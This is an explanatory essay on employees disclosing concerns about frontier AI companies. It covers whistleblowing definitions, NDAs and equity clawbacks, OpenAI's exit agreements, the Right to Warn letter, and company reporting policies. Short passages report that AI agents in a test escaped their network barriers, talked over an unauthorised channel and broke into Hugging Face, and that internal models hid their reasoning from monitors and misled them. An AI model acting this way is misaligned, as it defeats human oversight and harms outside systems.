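# Employee Disclosure of Concerns About AI Systems

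## What employee disclosure is and how it came up in AI

Employee disclosure of concerns about AI systems occurs when a current or former worker on these systems tells others about a danger or wrongdoing they encountered on the job. Most are researchers, engineers and safety staff at frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These firms include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. The concerns have ranged from a company policy that let chatbots talk "sensually" with children to the possibility that future systems will escape human control. Other industries have long called this whistleblowing, and scholars and courts were debating its boundaries decades before anyone applied the word to AI.

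### Whistleblowing and the acts that resemble it

Most researchers start from the definition of whistleblowing that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They define it as the disclosure, by a present or former member of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on it. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and so has to persuade someone who has it. The practice must also lie outside what the organisation may properly do, so suggesting a better way to run a legitimate activity is a different form of dissent. Near and Miceli include people whose job is to report problems, such as internal auditors. This matters for AI because several of those who have spoken out were safety researchers.

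The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply to AI. A company that trains ever more capable models is doing what it has told investors and the public it will do, so an employee who finds this reckless is objecting to the business itself. Near and Miceli accepted that what counts as illegitimate depends on the whistleblower's judgment. *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, by Kumar and Santoro, extends the definition to misconduct that poses only a potential danger to the public interest. For AI, it helps to go further and define whistleblowing as an insider telling someone who may be able to act about conduct the insider thinks is wrong or dangerous.

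Leaking overlaps with whistleblowing. The Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation, describes a leaker as an anonymous source who passes on unauthorised and often sensitive information about an employer's inner workings, and a whistleblower as someone who releases information that shows serious wrongdoing, mismanagement, waste or another abuse of public trust. An anonymous source can also be a whistleblower. The Society of Professional Journalists' *The Whistleblower Project* gives that label to Mark Felt, the FBI official who secretly helped the Watergate reporters. It also reports a complaint from Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project that "leaker" is a label for discrediting people.

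Whistleblowing differs from leaking in what the information reveals, and in AI the line between them can be blurry. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees at frontier AI companies, collected 16 cases of unnamed insiders speaking out between March 2025 and February 2026 in *Anonymous Sources*. One case is whistleblowing on any definition: more than 30 present and former xAI workers described users asking the Grok chatbot for child sexual abuse material, and the company had filed no reports of such material with the US clearing house in 2024. In another, three people revealed that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, had closed no data-centre deals six months after its announcement. This embarrassed the company, but it is closer to a leak, since a late project is not in itself wrongdoing.

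A critical resignation statement combines "exit", leaving an organisation, with "voice", speaking up about it, a distinction Near and Miceli borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers who worked on safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Such a statement becomes whistleblowing when it tells outsiders something about the company's conduct. If the author writes only that they have lost confidence in the leadership, readers learn little beyond one well-placed person's judgement.

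An open letter usually asks for something and rests on facts already public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It is hard to describe a petition as whistleblowing against an employer that supports it. An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was more confrontational. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff urged their own leaders to refuse Pentagon demands over mass surveillance and autonomous killing (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). That letter was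 also a petition, and its signers had no secret to reveal.

AI employees who give their names have mostly resigned with a statement, signed a letter, or offered an expert opinion in public. Confidential facts have more often come from unnamed people through the press. AIWI's *Case Studies* contains only six cases with named insiders, two of which concern Tesla and Facebook, and AIWI counted more anonymous AI safety cases in one year than named ones in nearly a decade. The collection is selective, and AIWI built it from public reports without asking the companies for their side, so it is at best a rough guide to the proportion of named and anonymous cases.

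### Three destinations

An employee can raise a concern in three ways. An internal report goes to managers, a compliance office or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, prosecutor or legislator. A public disclosure goes to the press or directly to the public, for example on social media. Scholars have disagreed about whether internal reporting is whistleblowing. Some reserve the word for complaints that leave the organisation, while others include complaints that go above the employee's immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli wrote their definition to cover both internal and external reports and left the question of how much the two differ to later research.

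Many people raise a concern through more than one channel. Four of the six named cases in AIWI's collection began inside the company and then went outside it: those of Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, and Shane Jones at Microsoft. Near and Miceli described this pattern as a cycle in which an employee first goes to someone like an ombudsman and, if there is no suitable response, starts again in public.

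A disclosure can be both external and public, as when someone testifies to legislators in an open hearing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, posted a statement on X in September 2026 and a month later told the New York City Council that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to the Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The 13 present and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 also wanted employees to be able to report to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which would be outside the company but would not have a regulator's powers. They accepted that employees should use a confidential process of this kind first, if an adequate one exists.

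### Disclosing a fact and disclosing a judgement

Some warnings about AI systems reveal facts that a company has kept to itself, while others express a judgement about the state of the technology. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and that some tests ran on earlier versions than the ones it released. Someone with access can check these facts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, backed up the account, according to AIWI. Coxon, by contrast, warned the council that the leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives that nobody assigned them. An outsider could reach that judgement from published research, and no single document would prove or refute it.

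UK law protects workers who disclose "information", and British employment tribunals have spent years deciding how that differs from making an allegation. In *Geduld* (2010), a dispute between directors of an insurance broker, the judge gave the example of a hospital. Telling a manager that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks conveys information, but saying that the hospital is breaching health and safety requirements is only an allegation. The Court of Appeal softened this distinction in *Kilraine* (2018). It held that a statement can be both, but must contain enough specific facts to count as information, and it found that the employee's own complaints contained too few (Whistleblowing International Network, *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth*).

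Forecasts fall in between. A senior salesman at Western Union, the money-transfer firm, told an internal investigation that the company had about a 30 per cent chance of meeting a target it had announced to investors unless it changed its approach. The tribunal accepted the estimate as information because it was based on his experience and knowledge of what was going on. *Whistling to no avail* (2018), a legal commentary on these cases, argues that courts should continue in this direction, because an expert's opinion can itself be evidence that something is wrong and a worker who raises an early alarm often holds only part of the picture. A safety researcher who estimates the chance that a model will evade its safeguards is in much the same position as the salesman, although the researcher's estimate can't be checked by counting shops at the end of the year, as the salesman's could.

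When an employee discloses a secret fact, outsiders can investigate it, but non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law exist to protect such facts. A judgement can often be expressed without revealing anything confidential, but the audience must decide how far to trust the speaker, and a non-disparagement clause, which bars criticism of the company, can still forbid it. Many warnings combine facts and judgements. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources made the factual claim that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. One researcher also predicted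 that models much smarter than people would be able to trick them successfully. That prediction is persuasive mainly because of the factual claim, which readers had no test results to check.

### What insiders can see

Whistleblowers are nearly always insiders. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least nine in ten worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. AI depends on insiders more than most industries do, because a few private companies hold the test results, the incident records and the plans for the next model. The central point of the Right to Warn letter was that these companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. Its signers wrote that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil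 society.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers on what they made public in 2024. The average was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for the measures taken against them and 15 per cent for the models' effects once in use. California, Illinois and New York have since tightened the rules with their own AI laws, but a draft federal bill would stop states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports, among other duties, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who follows the companies closely (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). Published plans still leave a lot out. Independent researchers can probe a model once the public can use it, but the models that worried the Axios sources were more powerful than any released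 model.

Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident from the company itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test, running with relaxed safeguards, got past the barriers that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in, and METR investigated it. METR found that about 1,200 software agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Sky News Arabia's *Former Google researcher warns of the risk of an AI pandemic* (in Arabic). The public got a detailed account because OpenAI was willing to disclose the incident, but disclosure by employees matters most when a company is unwilling to do so.

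The argument predates current AI models. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about biased algorithms, Katyal pointed to the same asymmetry between the firms that design AI and everyone else, and proposed whistleblower protection to counter trade secrecy. If an algorithm keeps a job advert from some people, for instance, they have no way of knowing it existed.

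### Why older whistleblower law fits badly

Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws to address fraud, corruption and breaches of safety rules, and these laws usually protect only reports of illegal conduct. Much of what AI employees fear is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous without breaking any law. Other concerns clearly fit the existing laws, such as the allegations about child abuse material at xAI or a false statement to investors.

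Legal protection may also be less clear when an employee warns of harm before it happens. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. The employee would have been reporting a prediction rather than an offence, and they think it is unclear whether current US law would have protected that person. A federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only when they come from government employees. British law is broader, since it covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, but the worker still has to provide information.

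Under the U.S. Code, a federal employee's objection to a lawful policy decision doesn't count as a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of a listed kind of wrongdoing. An appeals court, quoted in a later ruling on FindLaw, said the act is "not a weapon in arguments over policy". The rule doesn't bind AI companies, but the worry behind it applies to them. Managers have to make contested decisions, such as whether six weeks of testing is enough for a new model, and if every objection were protected they could hardly discipline anyone who had once disagreed with them. Most whistleblower laws would cover an employee who can show that the company promised regulators six weeks of testing and did two. An employee who thinks six weeks is too short is offering a judgement rather than evidence of wrongdoing, though for AI that may well be the more important warning.

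### The main cases

- **December 2020:** Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, leaves the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.
- **June 2022:** Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, says publicly that the company's conversational AI system LaMDA is sentient.
- **May 2024:** News breaks that OpenAI has pressed departing staff to sign sweeping silence agreements or lose equity they had already earned, an episode that Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount.
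- **June 2024:** Thirteen present and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter.
- **February to November 2026:** Safety researchers resign in public, Coxon testifies in New York, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warn anonymously about unreleased models.

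## What keeps AI employees silent

An employee of a frontier AI company who wants to warn outsiders faces several restraints at once. Most are ordinary terms of American employment, which companies in many industries use for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. AI companies differ mainly in how they pay. Much of an employee's wealth may be in shares of a private company, and the employer has a large say in whether the employee can ever sell them.

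### Dismissal, contracts and secrets

Under at-will employment, the usual US rule, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Most OpenAI staff work on these terms and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Judges have added an exception for dismissals that offend a clear public policy, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that whistleblowers often can't predict whether it will apply, because the outcome depends heavily on how a particular court sees the facts. An engineer who objects to a risky but lawful product launch therefore has little legal protection to rely on.

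Tech companies also commonly have staff sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal confidential information. Few new recruits turn down a job over this. US courts give great weight to freedom of contract and usually let adults sign away whatever rights they choose. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but employees can't be sure of that before they speak out. LawAI adds that a very broad NDA can deter whistleblowers even if the company wrote it out of caution, with no wish to hide anything.

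Employees can fear an NDA that no court would uphold. Most of the specialists whom the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) thought that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage people from reporting wrongdoing. They said this happens even when an NDA is unenforceable, because the people who signed it may not know that. Two added that the cost of a lawyer can stop someone from finding out. GAO spoke to officials at four federal agencies and to six organisations that help would-be whistleblowers or advise employers and recipients of reports. It did not survey employees, so the finding reflects expert judgement and does not show how many workers stay silent for this reason. Some federal rules void contracts that block reports to a particular agency, but employees who don't know about these rules may still be deterred.

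A non-disparagement clause goes further than an NDA, since it also bars criticism that reveals nothing confidential.

Trade secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and, in some cases, criminal charges. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who pass a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If a company's tests show that a model can help someone build a weapon, and the company releases it anyway without breaking any law, a tester who takes the results to the government falls outside the immunity.

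LawAI gives two good reasons for protecting these secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's methods by hiring one well-placed employee, and a public account of a dangerous capability might help a hostile government reproduce it. The argument is strong for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods, but much weaker for the fact that a company cut its testing short, which a rival could hardly use.

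Many US employment contracts also contain a forced arbitration clause, in which the employee agrees in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Sayidali and colleagues say companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. A dismissed researcher may still win, but former colleagues will probably never hear of the case, so they can't use it to judge what would happen to them if they spoke up.

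Foreign staff who are dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled employees, needs an employer as sponsor, and after a dismissal generally has up to 60 days to find a new one, change status or leave. For someone with children in an American school, that deadline may matter more than any contract, though nobody seems to have measured how often it keeps AI staff quiet. Outside testers need access to the models for their work, and a company can withdraw it by suspending their accounts.

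The industry is also small, and employees' reputations follow them between employers. In essays published in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described AI researchers in San Francisco as a "weirdly-small circle" who work together by day and socialise at weekends. One of GAO's specialists thought that whistleblowers may expect some retaliation at work but that being blacklisted from their whole field harms them more.

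The later careers of people who signed the Right to Warn letter under their own names suggest that this fear can be exaggerated. Two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, later worked at Anthropic. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton runs a research centre. Competition probably helped, since a critic of one AI company can be a good recruit for another. But these researchers had skills in heavy demand, and people in less specialised jobs can't count on finding work as easily. At least one of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI collected was still unemployed when AIWI wrote about them.

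### Why shares can matter more than salary

AI companies usually give new employees a salary and shares, or units that behave like shares. The shares vest over time, meaning employees gradually earn the right to keep them, and anyone who leaves or loses the job gives up those that haven't vested. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and left with no stock, because none vests there before six months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

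Employees own their vested shares. At a listed company such as Google or Meta, they can sell them on the stock market. At a private company, they usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which buyers offer a set price for the shares. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

This gives a private company two possible threats against someone who has already left. It can claim a contractual right to cancel vested shares, or it can exclude the holder from the next sale. An excluded former employee keeps the shares but may wait years for any money. Sayidali and colleagues call equity in this industry "both the paycheck and the leash", and they doubt that the AI whistleblower bills before Congress clearly treat cancelling it as retaliation. A stock market listing would end a company's control over sales, but not its hold over unvested shares.

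Shares can also make a warning less believable. When AI staff say that their product could be catastrophically powerful, sceptics suspect them of advertising it. Coxon responded to that suspicion by telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they promised silence. The arrangement became public because of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there for two years on governance and safety. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular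 with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. A profile in TIME described this as putting his "freedom to speak up" ahead of money. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal what he had seen there.

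On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Former employees who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage that Futurism quoted. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps to explain why it had stayed secret. In a comment that AIWI quotes, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk about it.

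The documents that Vox obtained over the following days also showed how OpenAI had pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped mentioning cancellation and instead wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days Vox published company documents that he and other senior executives had signed, which Gizmodo said suggested that he had known. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them in full, but he was responsible for what he signed. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having lied to employees about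 how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov, who by then worked for Anthropic, made the declaration in support of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their promises not to criticise the company, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported, and promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to NBC Los Angeles, the release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

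The policy continued to affect former employees after it ended. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, yet only five had said publicly that the company had released them. One former employee noticed that the original terms still forbade mentioning the agreement, so they asked human resources for permission before telling anyone about the release. Another, whose reply appears in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, learned from lawyers only after signing that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. These are anecdotes, but they come from inside the industry and fit what GAO's specialists described.

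Press coverage did more than any court to end the arrangement. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements broke federal whistleblower rules, and five senators wrote to Altman. No enforcement action has become public. LawAI notes that OpenAI's apology did not change contract law, so by default another AI company could still ask its staff to sign a similar agreement.

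### An illustration of what speaking up can cost

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher at a private AI company earns $300,000 a year, holds $2 million in vested shares, and has another $800,000 in shares due to vest over the next two years. The researcher is thinking of criticising the company in public. The expected cost of each possible loss is its size multiplied by the researcher's estimate of its probability. In the first case, the researcher believes the company can take back vested shares, and in the second, a lawyer has explained that it almost certainly can't.

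| Possible loss | Size | Chance without advice | Expected cost | Chance after advice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | $2,000,000 | 20% | $400,000 | 2% | $40,000 |
| Dismissal (unvested shares and six months' pay) | $950,000 | 50% | $475,000 | 50% | $475,000 |
| Legal fees | $100,000 | 30% | $30,000 | 30% | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $905,000 | | $545,000 |

Without advice, speaking up has an expected cost of about three years' salary. That cost falls by $360,000 after the lawyer's explanation, which shows how much a term can deter people even if it would fail in court. At the researcher's estimate of a 15 per cent chance, the threat to vested shares alone has an expected cost of a full year's salary. Of the $545,000 that remains after the advice, $400,000 comes from unvested shares, which an at-will employer can take away by dismissing the researcher.

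The average loss understates the harm when a family could lose most of its wealth. Economists often account for this by measuring wellbeing with the logarithm of wealth, so that each lost dollar hurts more as a person gets poorer. Suppose a family has 85 per cent of its wealth in the shares, the proportion Kokotajlo reported, and a 10 per cent chance of losing them. Its average loss is 8.5 per cent of its wealth, but on the logarithmic measure it would give up about 17 per cent to avoid the risk, because 1 − 0.15^0.1 ≈ 0.17. The benefits of the warning go almost entirely to other people. The researcher would therefore do better financially to keep quiet, and needs some other motive to speak.

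### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and Ziegler helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 people published on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox article. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to sign by name.

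Some employees remain cautious even when their employer agrees with the message. On 28 July 2026 the public list for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, and 267 had chosen to remain anonymous. Some of those 267 may have disliked publicity.

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

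1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
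4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but the wording does not specify who decides that a process has failed. A company that investigates and rejects a complaint will think the process worked, while the employee who made it may well disagree.

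OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to its new safety committee and the anonymous hotline it opened in April 2024. A company hotline meets part of the second principle, but it doesn't reach regulators or an independent body. Ziegler told CNN that it was hard to tell from outside how seriously the company took its commitments. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

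In July 2024, after people began discussing non-disparagement terms in Anthropic's severance agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. He added that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. By January 2026, an index of AI companies' safety practices gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection, according to AIWI.

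Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories accused their employers of recklessness without giving many details. Confidentiality explains part of this, since Kokotajlo and others had promised not to reveal such details. The lack of detail also left readers with little to check, and companies could ignore the letter without denying any particular fact.

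### How earlier whistleblowers fared

The best figures on what happens to people who speak up come from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, published in March 2026 by Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, examines a random sample of cases from lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. None concerns a frontier AI company. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the lower end and as a "yes" for the upper end.

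Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four of the 30 people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent, while the rest saw little change. At least 47 per cent had faced social pressure not to report, at least 43 per cent had feared retaliation, and at least 40 per cent had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

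At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive. Many also had other motives, and at least a third appeared to bear a grudge. Whistleblowers have reason to present themselves as high-minded, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before assigning a motive. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, because most accounts of a person's motives originate with that person.

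A more serious limit is that the sample contains only well-known people who spoke up and drew attention, and nobody who stayed silent, so it cannot show how much any restraint deters employees. It may also misstate how common retaliation is, because a dramatic dismissal can make a case famous, while an employee whose manager listened and fixed the problem rarely becomes well known. The paper attributes the small share who sought anonymity, 13 per cent, to its choice of famous cases. For predicting what AI staff would face, the figures support little more than the conclusion that retaliation is common enough to be a reasonable fear.

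Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) had similar findings in an earlier study of 26 people who had sued pharmaceutical companies under a US law that lets private individuals bring fraud cases on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15 to 25 per cent. Beri and Baker report that the three leading motives in that study were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all of them could hope for a payment. Thirteen of the 26 described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. The two studies found similar motives despite sampling people in different ways, which makes the finding more credible, although both rely heavily on what whistleblowers say about themselves.

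Nobody has yet published comparable figures for AI companies. AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. To keep impostors out without identifying anyone, the organisers recruit through known routes and include questions that only an insider would answer correctly. The results, which AIWI plans to publish in a report, would be the first to include people who decided not to speak. Volunteers may be unusually worried or bold, however, so the results may not represent all staff.

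### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Retaliation is hard to count when the reason for a dismissal is disputed. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that after a security incident he had sent board members a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against theft by foreign governments. He said that the human resources department gave him a formal warning for the memo, and that the company told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI maintained that the security concerns he had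 raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

In a second, more recent case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

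In both cases OpenAI gave a reason that would justify dismissal if true, but the timing also fits retaliation. Both explanations could be partly right. Aschenbrenner agreed that he had shared a document outside the company, and a manager already annoyed by his memo might have punished him for it more severely than usual. Settling the matter would require knowing what the decision-makers wrote to each other and how they had treated other employees who did the same thing, and the company holds those records. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts which explanation is right, and colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns may not be able to either.

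Official statistics show that retaliation investigations in other workplaces seldom produce a clear answer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, found reasonable cause to believe an employer had retaliated in only 23 cases in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO. Another 868 complaints ended in settlements, which may compensate the worker but do not establish why the employer acted.

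## Reporting inside the company and to government

Employees who speak up despite these restraints usually start inside the company. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2021 report to Congress by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to which three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to fix the problem internally. AI researchers may be even more inclined to start there, because arguing about whether a model is safe is part of their job.

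### How OpenAI handles an internal report

OpenAI has published the fullest description of its reporting system. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct, meaning breaches of law or company rules, from "AI Safety Concerns", meaning good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm. A safety concern counts even if nobody has broken a rule.

An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, usually from one of its compliance, employee relations or security teams. The investigator collects documents, interviews those involved, and decides the outcome with the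 appropriate manager. The person who reported should get an update within 30 days, and in retaliation cases the company may check on them again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. If the allegations are serious, the company may tell the board's audit committee.

Safety concerns follow a looser process. OpenAI prefers staff to raise them in ordinary discussions about research and launches, but staff can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance staff consult experts and consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. Otherwise they may take it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

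If an engineer thought that six weeks of testing was too short for a new model, the compliance team would check whether the people responsible had heard the objection, without deciding whether the engineer was right. This is understandable, because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question, but it means that the concerns most specific to AI get the weaker process.

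The system can also fail at almost every step, starting with the choice of who receives the report. OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through the legal team, which, as Transformer pointed out, would also have to defend the company against them. The 2026 version gives the compliance team the central role. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) says the company fully or partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but finds it unclear how independent the compliance team is of executives. It also finds no way to appeal, and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The compliance team therefore largely controls what the board hears.

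Even when the technology works, the contents of an anonymous report can help identify who sent it. If only four people saw a test, a report about it narrows the search to those four. OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*. It compared news articles with internal messages, email and documents to find who had access to the leaked information. Nobody has shown that OpenAI used it against people who report through the hotline, but employees who know about it may trust a promise of anonymity less.

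The promise not to retaliate may also give employees little legal protection. AIWI warns that a company policy creates no enforceable rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that standard at-will employment terms probably override it.

Companies do not always act on concerns that employees raise internally. xAI's safety team raised concerns about child sexual abuse material, and AIWI reports that the company did not act on them.

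### The campaign to publish policies

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies. It found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not done so. OpenAI, the sixth company it examined, had published its policy only after the row over its exit agreements. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) asked for two levels of openness. The first is publishing the whole policy, and the second is also publishing results, such as how many reports the company received, how it resolved them and how many people complained of retaliation. Supporters included Transparency International, the Government Accountability Project and Stuart Russell. Transformer reported that one AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

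Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. AIWI pointed out that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. The most thorough later check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, when four of the six companies still had no public policy and Anthropic's was only partial. None of the six had reached AIWI's second level. By comparison, 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

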